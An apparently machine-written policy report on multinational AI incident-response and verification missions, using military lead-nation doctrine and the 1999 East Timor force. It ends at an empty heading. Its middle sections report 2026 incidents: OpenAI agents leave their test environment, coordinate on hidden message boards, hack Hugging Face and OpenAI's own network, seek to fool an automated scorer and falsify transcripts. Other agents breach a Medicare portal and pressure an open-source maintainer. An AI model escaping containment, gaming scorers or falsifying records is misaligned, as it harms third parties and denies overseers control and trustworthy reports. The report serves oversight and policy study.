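# Multinational missions for AI incident response and verification: their mandates and lead states

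## What an AI mission led by one state would do

A multinational mission for artificial intelligence (AI) would be a team from several countries that responds to a serious AI incident, monitors how states and companies develop AI, or checks that they keep an agreement about it. One state would organise and command the team under a written mandate. As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence of such a mission. Governments have run comparable missions for decades in peacekeeping, ceasefire monitoring, weapons inspection, air-crash investigation and cyber defence. Whether to create one for AI became a pressing question in 2026, when rogue AI agents tried to hack businesses and governments and sometimes succeeded, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

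An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm or acts outside its authorised limits. The lead state organises and commands a multinational mission and supplies its core staff or forces. Contributing states give people, money or equipment to a mission that another state leads. The host state is the state where the mission works, either on its territory or in its companies. An incident can have several host states, because a company in one country may run its model on servers in another and cause damage in a third. The mandate is the text that authorises the mission and sets its tasks, powers, area, duration and reporting.

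### Three kinds of work

Incident response means containing an incident, finding its cause and helping those affected. Suppose a software agent that a company is testing gets out of the test environment and starts altering appointment records in hospitals in two neighbouring countries. The two governments ask for help, and another state sends thirty specialists from six countries. The team needs the agent's logs, the time-stamped record of its commands and messages, to learn which systems it reached. It also needs the hospitals' own network records, since an agent that can break in may also be able to delete its traces. To reproduce the behaviour, the team has to run the model again, which requires the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or supervised access to them on the company's machines. The engineers who set up the test can explain what instructions they gave.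 Somebody at the data centre must also have the authority to cut the agent off, because the team cannot contain the incident if it is only allowed to observe.

Poorer countries would struggle to do this alone. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, cited a count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

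Monitoring means continuously observing and reporting what parties do, without power to stop it. Suppose two rival states admit observers to their eight largest data centres for a year while they negotiate limits on AI. The observers count chips, read electricity meters, note when a large training run seems to begin and talk to shift managers. Both governments get the same weekly report. If one side doubles its chips, the observers report the increase and continue monitoring. They need steady access to buildings and people, but they can do most of this work without access to a model's weights.

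Verification has a sharper purpose: checking whether a party keeps a stated commitment, to a standard that other parties accept. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, argue that it can help countries pursue shared safety commitments with more confidence that others are upholding them. Imagine a promise to train no model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP). A training run uses roughly

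C = N × F × u × t

operations, where N is the number of chips, F the peak speed of each chip per second, u the fraction of that peak which the run achieves, and t the time in seconds. With 20,000 chips at 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40% of peak, a site performs about 6.9 × 10²³ operations a day and needs some 145 days to reach the limit. With 100,000 chips it needs 29.

A hidden hall of chips would invalidate the finding, so the inspectors in this example need serial numbers, purchase records and some right to visit undeclared sites. Because the same chips can serve ordinary customers or train a forbidden model, the inspectors also need records of what the chips computed and a way to test those records, for instance by re-running a sample of the declared work and comparing the results. Staff interviews help with what the machines do not record.

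Technical verification tools are not ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* by David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert. He thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on means such as inspectors and satellites, and that the data centres could restart once better tools existed. If he is right, an early verification mission would need a lot of people.

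Keeping the three jobs apart matters because a response team inside a laboratory might come across signs that the company broke a training limit. If the mandate lets the team report this, other companies will have a reason not to call for help in an emergency.

### Who commands

Armed forces have written most of the doctrine on how one state can run other states' people. The standard text is the Multinational Interoperability Council's *The Lead Nation Concept in Coalition Operations* (2000), a paper from a forum then made up of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. "Lead nation" is the military name for the lead state. It provides the commander and the framework for command, and it organises planning, communications, intelligence support and supply. It also speaks for the coalition to the rest of the world. The Multinational Interoperability Council's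 *Coalition Building Guide* (2015) adds that the lead nation provides most of the headquarters staff and is likely to dictate the working language and procedures. (NATO calls this role the "framework nation" and uses "lead nation" for a state that handles one specialised support function, which causes some confusion.)

Military doctrine recognises three command structures. In one of them, the lead nation structure, all members place their forces under the control of one state. That state's officers dominate the headquarters, but each national contingent usually stays together. An AI mission organised this way would take its head, forensic laboratory and working language from the lead state, and other members would supply groups of specialists.

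A parallel structure has no overall commander. Each side keeps its own headquarters, and a coordination centre passes information between them. In the 1991 Gulf War, Western forces served under an American commander and Arab forces under a Saudi one, according to *Command Structure for Coalition Operations* by Colonel Sylvain Lescoutre of the Canadian Forces College. Doctrine writers mostly dislike this arrangement. The council's 2000 paper ranks it as probably the least desirable, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Multinational Operations* (2019), the current American manual cited here, advises commanders to avoid it if they can. But Lescoutre cites a 1997 US Army manual that describes it as the simplest structure to set up and often the preferred one, and he recommends it for coalitions with very diverse cultures. American inspectors seem unlikely to serve under a Chinese chief, or Chinese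 inspectors under an American one, so an AI agreement between the two countries might well start with two teams and a shared office.

The integrated structure has a single commander and a staff from all the member states, mixed down to the lowest level the task requires. NATO is the usual example. Lescoutre also counts the UN forces in the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda as integrated, and relays a warning that uneven experience and staff training weaken such headquarters. The Multinational Interoperability Council doubted in 2000 that an ad hoc coalition could fully integrate. A permanent international AI inspectorate would resemble this model and would presumably take years to build.

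Real missions mix the types. Singapore, South Korea, Turkey and Pakistan took turns commanding a counter-piracy task force during 2010, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In Mali, France planned the operation and provided the combat forces, but the supporting states kept operational control of their own units.

No lead state gets complete command, whatever the structure. The American manual describes at least two chains of command in every multinational operation, one national and one multinational, because governments almost never give up national command. They give the multinational commander defined authority, with conditions. In an AI mission, a contributing state might allow its analysts to examine logs but forbid them to share a classified technique with colleagues from other states.

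### Where the right to enter comes from

A capable lead state still needs a legal basis. The Multinational Interoperability Council assumed that operations would have a mandate under international law from the UN Security Council "or a similarly authoritative body". France entered a formal reservation to those words because it holds that only the UN can authorise such operations, and it repeated the objection in the 2015 guide. The Joint Chiefs of Staff take a broader view and list the UN, alliances, treaties and coalition agreements as possible legitimising authorities. An alliance can authorise its own members to act together, but its vote does not by itself give them the right to enter a state outside the alliance.

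Consent is the host state's agreement to a mission's presence and to particular acts on its territory. Only the UN Security Council has a general power to override a refusal, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it authorise measures that bind states, including force. Such a decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. The United States and China, the two countries BetaKit describes as leading the AI race, both hold vetoes. A Chapter VII mission to an American or Chinese laboratory against its government's will is therefore close to impossible, but one to a third country where a model is doing harm or someone has hidden a data centre is conceivable.

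Host consent on its own is quicker. A government can invite a team within hours, and the team may then do whatever the invitation covers, but the government can later narrow or withdraw the terms. An invitation also doesn't apply in other countries. In the hospital case, the two affected countries can let specialists into their hospitals, but a company under another state's law holds the logs and weights. Even that company's home government may need a domestic statute before it can force the company to hand them over.

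States that sign an inspection treaty consent to inspections in advance. Inspectors can then visit under agreed rules, and a party that refuses them entry breaks a legal obligation. But a treaty takes years to negotiate and binds only the states that join. Inspectors also have only the rights set out in its text, so a treaty that covers only declared data centres gives them no right to enter an undeclared one.

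An agreement between the parties can be much simpler than a treaty, as when two sides in a conflict sign a truce and ask an outsider to monitor it. They can write one in weeks and give the observers as much access as both sides will accept. It places no obligations on non-parties, and in practice it lasts only as long as both sides want it to.

Another route is delegation under a standing rule, as in civil aviation. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the state where an aircraft crashes must open an investigation and may delegate the work to another state, so the procedure is already in place when a crash happens. The delegate gets an investigator's access to wreckage, recorders and witnesses, but may not use force or punish anyone. The first state cannot delegate powers it never had. Governments did not adopt an equivalent rule for AI in the 2026 declarations.

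A mission can rest on several of these at once. The hospital team would probably need the consent of two governments and a separate agreement with the company's home state.

### Why one leader, and why not

The main argument for a single lead state is speed. Multinational command can be slower than national command, as the Multinational Interoperability Council concedes in its 2015 guide, and a state with a standing headquarters can cut some of the delay. In July 1950 the UN asked the United States to lead the force in Korea, and General Douglas MacArthur, who already had a headquarters in the region, had the command a day later. Lescoutre concludes that a coalition that must intervene fast should have a strong lead state, based in the region, with its existing staff intact.

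Daniel, Williams and Smith (2015), in *Deploying Combined Teams*, examined 41 partnerships between national contingents in eight UN peacekeeping operations from 2004 to 2014. Deploying as part of a team took the larger partners more money and time than deploying alone. Separate paperwork for each small partner was so burdensome that some UN officials preferred to have the lead state negotiate one memorandum for everyone.

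This case is strongest for incident response, where an agent may still be running and useful logs may be lost. It is much weaker for verification, because a verification mission can take months to assemble and depends on both sides believing its reports.

The standard objection to a mission led by one state is that the leader may be partial. The Multinational Interoperability Council accepted in 2000 that a state which the parties to a conflict do not see as an "honest broker" may be the wrong leader despite its other strengths, and it put political acceptability above everything else. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that coalition partners are sensitive to anything that seems to favour the lead nation's interests. The problem is worse with AI because a mission has to examine things that are worth stealing. A lead state with its own AI industry would send people to look at a competitor's weights,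 chip stocks and security holes. A state without such an industry has less to gain but may lack people who can read the logs. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes Australia as a provider of verification, though China would have to accept an American ally in the role.

The other worry is dependence on one government. An American president can end US participation in a multinational operation at any time, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff note. If the lead state leaves, the mission loses its commander, headquarters and communications, not just one state's contribution. Coalitions can reduce both problems by giving contributing states deputy posts, rotating the lead, or assigning whole functions to different states (one might run the forensic work and another the chip counts). Each remedy reduces some of the speed that made a single leader attractive.

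### No mission in the field

News coverage up to 4 December 2026 shows no sign that any government or international body had sent a multinational AI mission of any of the three kinds, though a small or secret team could have gone unnoticed. The public agreements made that autumn all stop well short of sending one.

The closest existing agreement to such a mission is the declaration of 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces the text and names nine national signatories and nine companies. They endorsed rapid alerts and timely information-sharing about serious incidents, but only "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration is voluntary, and Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa told Global News, in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, that it would never work without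 people to do the follow-up. Neither the American nor the Chinese government had signed when BetaKit reported on it.

Other initiatives are at an earlier stage. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and for a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year and to establish independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The summit's closing statement was a political appeal, and Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from the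 United States or China.

The United States leads an AI coalition of sorts. In mid-November, it and nine partners signed a declaration on the security of AI supply chains, with working groups on policy, adoption and security, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The published account mentions neither inspections nor incident response. Six American technology companies have also promised the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of December, according to a statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). That arrangement is national and voluntary, and the companies would hire their own auditor.

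## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and who investigated them

There was no multinational mission to call on in 2026, so companies and national agencies investigated that year's AI incidents themselves. Two of the incidents have a detailed public record of who knew what and when. In June, an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools) opened non-public files on an Australian health statistics website. Australia did not learn of it until September. In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Both incidents involved agents that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was running internally.

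### Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, with reduced safeguards, could attack software. The test, called ExploitGym, was supposed to stay inside isolated virtual computers. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but the date Hugging Face shut the agents out comes from the blogger Philipp Dubach.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
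|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training leave messages for one another and reach the internet, against OpenAI's restrictions | One team inside OpenAI notices some of this |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service; OpenAI rebuilds it and in doing so erases the messages | OpenAI's security team knows of a security problem, but the leaders of the response do not know about the message board |
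| 8–10 July | Agents set up a new message board and regain internet access | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents work inside Hugging Face's production systems until the company cuts them off | Hugging Face knows it has an intruder |
| 13–19 July | Agents turn back to OpenAI's own network and gain administrator access to a research cluster | Apparently nobody, until an alert on 19 July |
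| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public knows that an AI agent did it, but not whose |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own alert to the attack | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | Hugging Face and the public |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took complete control of at least one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but for eight days, until OpenAI came forward, it did not know which model had powered the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings that its models were getting out of their test environments.

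Each company investigated its own side of the incident, Hugging Face with outside forensic specialists and OpenAI with the security firm CrowdStrike, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. When OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

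A small outside team investigated separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the team's six days on OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They were there at OpenAI's invitation and had no legal authority. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. Their scope excluded the earlier events in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI's handling of the incident.

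The first visit was meant to last two days, but OpenAI asked the three investigators back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. This was too much for three people to read in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

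About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Early accounts, such as Fortune (2026), described the agents as looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI also describes this aim, but still lists the search for ready-made solutions as one of the main reasons for the attack. The outside investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated.

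Another government deciding how far to trust this report should know that OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The three investigators say that, except where noted, the company removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting the report. That influence is a good reason not to depend on invitations. METR has called for investigators to trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and to check whether the developer's fixes would work. According to The Decoder, this could take weeks or months and would need deep access.

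### The Medicare portal

The Australian incident did much less damage, but news of it spread far more slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman.

Between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in an internal test got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told Information Age that the data consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

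OpenAI's security staff had documented the breach by 12 August, in a review of past agent activity that the company began after the Hugging Face attack. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September they emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Agency staff found it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email.

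The news took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI did not notice the breach for up to 54 of those days, then knew about it for at least another 29 without telling Australia. It attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The last nine days passed after the Australian government had been told. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had even met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Australia's systems also missed the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

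Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. He also announced a forensic investigation, with help from the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency), and a rapid review of how the government handles such incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the prime minister's department ran the review with the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute, two other bodies and Services Australia, the agency that had overlooked the email.

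These bodies had authority over the government's own systems, so they could examine the portal and its logs, but OpenAI held the agent and the full record of its run. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence. There is no public sign that Australian officials ran the model or read the complete transcript, so they probably had to rely on the company's account of much of what the agent did before and after it reached the portal.

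On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but it did not release the review's findings. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports one finding, that the agent accessed no sensitive personal data. The published recommendations ask officials to "consider" mandatory reporting within a time limit, which EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes creates no duty yet. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* describes a stronger requirement, that companies will have to report rogue behaviour immediately. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027.

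Parliament's inquiry into AI made more information public than the review did. Besides the timeline, it obtained a written answer from the Australian Federal Police, who had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, according to *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* in the Czech magazine Computertrends. No such law exists yet, so companies decide for themselves whether to disclose breaches.

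### When a government body runs the test

In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, gave several agents a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real projects and people, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm.

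AISI had left internet access on and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to measure what the models could do at their most capable. The figure of 10 in 122, about 8%, is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary AI products misbehave. The episode suggests that a professional evaluator can lose control of a test in much the same way as a company. AISI disclosed it on 4 August, and by 1 October had described extra network isolation and live monitoring.

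AISI was in the same position as OpenAI because it designed the test, held the records and decided what to publish. Institutes like AISI employ many of the people who could staff a multinational mission. If one of these institutes had caused the incident under investigation, its staff could hardly lead the inquiry, so the mission's mandate would need to name someone else in advance to lead it.

### The American definition of a control incident

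On 16 October, three US agencies issued ten voluntary incident response practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies are the standards body NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology), the electronic intelligence agency NSA (National Security Agency) and the cyber defence agency CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). They write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI" because a recent executive order tells federal agencies to, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

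National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures can be implicit, but the operator must use them to define the task or to keep humans in oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. A near-miss falls short of a control incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. OpenAI's control incident caused a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face.

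The Medicare breach seems to fit the definition, since OpenAI had asked for spending figures, not a break-in. AISI's runs also fit. But the definition excludes cases where an agent follows hidden instructions planted by an attacker, where someone has secretly tampered with its model, where a criminal tells it to attack a hospital, or where it makes a harmful mistake while staying within its limits. NIST may cover misuse and malfunction in separate guidance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

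Critics have also complained that the practices neglect the victims. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, points out that none of the organisations hit in 2026 was training or testing an agent at the time, and that the practices are mainly for organisations that do. Mitiga has an interest in this argument because it sells security services to potential victims. The agencies do recommend notifying affected parties. Companies may also voluntarily report to NIST and the NSA and, where appropriate, inform the public, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Under these practices, Australia would still have had to wait for OpenAI's email.

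This definition is also hard to use in a mandate, because whether an event counts depends on who directed the agent, and the victim usually can't tell. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent had carried it out, but not whose agent it was or whether anyone had ordered the attack. If a mission could deploy only after a control incident, Hugging Face could not have shown that it qualified. A mandate would work better if deployment depended on what happened to the victim and investigators determined the cause afterwards.

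### What a mission could have added

A mission would have been most useful for producing findings that other states could trust. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching records of billions of agent runs. Other governments that run public data portals would like to know whether that search was thorough and whether it turned up their own sites, but at present they have only OpenAI's assurance. Investigators from several countries could have tested the search method on a sample of runs and reported to all the governments involved, without publishing details that would help attackers. The same question applies to other AI companies. A TechRadar article counts about 30 incidents that four companies disclosed between July and October, estimates the real number at more than 80, and says that about half reached an outside party.

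It could also have compared evidence from both companies. The main datasets that Wijk and colleagues used came from OpenAI, and agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. Hugging Face's logs recorded the same events, so with both companies' consent, one team could have checked the transcripts against them. This would have shown where the transcripts were wrong and might have revealed activity that OpenAI had not captured. Some evidence was already gone, because OpenAI had accidentally erased the first message board in early July, before anyone outside the company knew there was a problem. Only a standing duty on companies to preserve records could have helped prevent that loss. The American agencies now recommend preserving model weights and test environments as far as an investigation needs them.

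Earlier notice is a more doubtful benefit. With a reporting duty and a contact point on call day and night, Australia might have avoided most of the 38-day delay between OpenAI's discovery and the message to the prime minister's office, but not the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. Most of that gain would come from the reporting duty, which a national law can impose without a mission. An international arrangement would help most where a company has no presence in the affected country. The leaders who called for an international body in September also asked governments to share reports of serious incidents.

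A mission could not have contained either incident. Hugging Face cut the agents off about two days after they entered its production systems, and no multinational team deploys that fast. The agent in the Medicare case had finished long before anyone knew. Foreign investigators also could not have gained access to OpenAI without the company's cooperation or the US government's help. OpenAI limited even the outsiders it invited to thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, on intellectual property grounds. It would have been unlikely to give officials from a dozen governments more without a legal obligation.

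### The case against a mission

Some people would say that these were engineering failures that companies and national agencies can deal with, and there is good evidence for this. The agents reached Hugging Face through Modal, a cloud platform. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said that a customer had left an access point open to anyone on the internet and that the platform itself was not compromised (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Hugging Face stopped the attack without government help. OpenAI quarantined the model chiefly responsible, delayed large training runs and tightened its isolation and monitoring. In Australia, where Marles called the impact "relatively minor", the breached portal was an outdated system, and the responsible minister asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected one.

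On this view, the remaining problem is late disclosure, and national law can fix it. Australia plans a regulator that can test models and impose penalties, and the companies say they would accept mandatory reporting. National regulation would be much cheaper than a mission and would not require foreign officials to handle a company's secrets.

The argument is convincing for containing and repairing incidents of this size, but weaker on detection and cause. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled the July security incident did not understand what was happening. The agents then stayed in OpenAI's network for six more days after Hugging Face had locked them out. OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training that rewarded similar cheating. Even if this is also an engineering failure, someone other than the engineers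 should check the repair, and in July nobody had the authority to require such a check.

National agencies also differ widely in their capabilities. Australia has a capable signals agency and an AI Safety Institute, yet Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, said after the breach that the country had "no federal oversight of AI models", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. A poorer country would have had even fewer resources. Both incidents were also easier to investigate because one company held the models and the logs and eventually admitted what had happened. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. If someone runs such a model on rented servers in a third country, the victim's government may have no developer to contact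 or logs to request, and would need the cooperation of the country hosting the servers.

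## The Australian-led force in East Timor, 1999

The outside investigators who went to OpenAI in July 2026 depended on an invitation from the company whose agents had done the damage. Australia faced a more dangerous version of this problem in September 1999, when it led a multinational force into East Timor with the consent of Indonesia, whose army had helped to organise the violence the force was sent to stop. The International Force East Timor (INTERFET) landed 16 days after the result of an independence vote set off the worst of that violence, and handed over to the United Nations about five months later.

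### Sixteen days

Indonesia invaded East Timor, a Portuguese colony, in 1975 and annexed it. In January 1999 Indonesia's president, B.J. Habibie, offered the territory a vote on its future. The UN Mission in East Timor (UNAMET) ran the ballot, and Indonesia kept responsibility for security. On 30 August, 78.5% of voters chose independence, according to *Regional Solutions for Regional Problems* (Prictor, 2012), a US Army War College paper by an Australian colonel.

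The result came out on 4 September, and pro-Indonesian militias began a campaign of killing and burning. Prictor counts more than 1,300 civilian deaths and 300,000 people displaced. In October the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, put the number displaced higher, at some 500,000 of 890,000 inhabitants, according to the United Nations' *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 1272 (1999), Council Authorizes Strength of 1,600 Police* (1999). Blaxland, then a serving Australian officer, recounts in *The Australian-led mission to East Timor* that Australian aircraft flew out hundreds of people, including unarmed UN staff, between 6 and 14 September.

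Indonesia at first tried to handle the crisis itself and declared martial law on 7 September. A Security Council delegation visited Jakarta and Dili, East Timor's capital. It reported that large parts of the Indonesian military and police had organised and backed the militias, according to a United Nations (1999) press release on the Council's 15 September meeting. President Bill Clinton and his defence secretary pressed the Indonesian government directly. Asia-Pacific leaders were meeting in Auckland that week, so Australia could recruit partners there. On 12 September Habibie agreed to accept an international force.

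Cotton, in *Australia's East Timor Experience*, has no doubt that Indonesia agreed to the force because it depended on international financial assistance. The Asian financial crisis had crippled its economy. A government that depends on foreign lenders is much easier to pressure than the United States or China would be over an AI incident in one of their laboratories.

Australia's foreign minister wrote to Annan on 14 September offering to lead the force. The Security Council met early the next morning and unanimously adopted resolution 1264 in a meeting that lasted 43 minutes. Indonesia's foreign minister, Ali Alatas, told the meeting that his government had placed no conditions on the force but was still negotiating details, including its composition and command structure. Some on the Indonesian side wanted only lightly armed troops from the region. Negotiators in New York needed two more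 days to settle the legal terms for the foreign soldiers' presence.

The force commander, Major General Peter Cosgrove, flew to Dili on 19 September to explain his plans to his Indonesian counterpart. He had intended to send the first troops in by helicopter, but liaison officers warned him that the Indonesian soldiers guarding the airport might react badly. The first special forces arrived on 20 September in ordinary transport planes, which left them exposed. A full battalion with armoured vehicles arrived by sea within four days, and patrols cleared the militias from Dili within six.

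### The mandate, clause by clause

The UN Security Council's *Security Council resolution 1264 (1999) on the situation in East Timor* (1999) begins with a finding that the situation was a threat to peace and security, which allowed the Council to act under Chapter VII. Its third paragraph authorises the force "pursuant to the request of the Government of Indonesia". INTERFET therefore had two legal bases. Indonesia's consent let INTERFET enter East Timor, while Chapter VII let it use force against the militias and would have kept its presence lawful if Indonesia had withdrawn that consent.

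The same paragraph sets three tasks:

- restore peace and security in East Timor
- protect and support UNAMET
- help humanitarian operations, "within force capabilities"

Only the third task has that qualification, so aid agencies could not demand more than the force had to spare. For all three tasks, participating states could take "all necessary measures", the Council's usual phrase for permission to use force.

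The resolution's only requirement about command is a "unified command structure". Its numbered paragraphs never name Australia, though the preamble welcomes the Australian foreign minister's letter. The Council authorised the participating states to act and gave the Secretary-General no command over them, so Australia could organise the headquarters as it liked. It expanded its own deployable joint headquarters and moved it to Dili. Cosgrove kept in touch with the other contingents through visits, briefings and personal contacts. Cotton thinks this worked well enough but might not have if the fighting had been serious.

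Indonesia kept formal responsibility for security until the result of the vote took effect. For the first weeks, its army and INTERFET therefore had overlapping duties in the same small territory, and the Indonesian force was larger. Cotton puts it at about 15,000 regular troops, while Prictor says that about 26,000 eventually withdrew. In Dili, INTERFET troops stopped a convoy of Indonesian soldiers and militiamen, who aimed weapons at them. The troops let the convoy pass. Investigators later found that the battalion involved had committed murders on its way through the territory.

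Participating states had to pay their own costs, though a trust fund accepted voluntary contributions. But Thailand made clear that it could join only if someone covered its expenses, and Australia's prime minister, John Howard, said publicly that participants' costs would be covered. Japan, whose constitution kept it from sending troops, gave about US$100 million to help developing countries take part. Without this support, the coalition would probably have been much whiter and richer, although Indonesia had asked for Asian troops.

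The force's leadership had to report to the Council periodically, starting within 14 days. Australia's mission to the UN submitted these reports, so the lead state was assessing its own performance. The fifth, which the United Nations (1999) circulated in December, describes operations as "highly successful". INTERFET had also flown local and foreign journalists into Dili at the start, with satellite equipment, and they could contradict an official report within hours. An AI mission working inside a company would have no such check unless its mandate provided one, because reporters would not be allowed to watch a forensic team read a model's logs.

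The Security Council set no end date for INTERFET. The force was to stay until a UN peacekeeping operation replaced it "as soon as possible", so Australia, as lead state, had to wait for the UN to be ready.

### Work the mandate left out

The Council demanded justice for those responsible for the violence but did not assign the force to investigate it. Soldiers found places where people had apparently been tortured and murdered, and had to record the evidence before the tropical climate destroyed it. They also detained suspected militiamen, although East Timor had no working jails or courts. INTERFET's sixth report, circulated by the United Nations (2000), lists policing, administration and investigations of possible crimes against humanity among the duties the force took on beyond its mandate. Good relations with the population made this possible. If the public had been less friendly, or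 if there had been serious complaints about how soldiers treated detainees, the lack of clear authority could have split the coalition.

The force also tried to disarm FALINTIL, the guerrilla army that had fought Indonesia for 24 years and now welcomed the foreign troops as liberators. It gave up after several tense incidents and let the guerrillas keep their weapons as long as they stayed in their camp.

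INTERFET and the Indonesian armed forces jointly investigated a clash on 10 October at Motaain, near the Indonesian border, an improvised arrangement that is of particular interest for incident response. (Cotton attributes a firefight on that border to conflicting maps and is presumably describing the same event.) Their report recommended better border management, and on 22 November the two sides signed an agreement that provided for checkpoints and regular coordination. The following January they agreed on a boundary line for military purposes. Neither side had to accept the other's account of the clash, and each needed the other's maps and witnesses. Both sides also had armed troops on the border, which gave Indonesia a strong reason to cooperate that an AI company would not have.

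The mandate was also limited to East Timor. Militias in Indonesian West Timor intimidated refugees in the camps and attacked across the border into Oecussi, a part of East Timor surrounded by Indonesian territory. At the end of January the UN estimated that about 120,000 refugees were still in West Timor. INTERFET could repel the raids, but its sixth report concluded that Indonesia would have to deal with their source.

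### Who sent what

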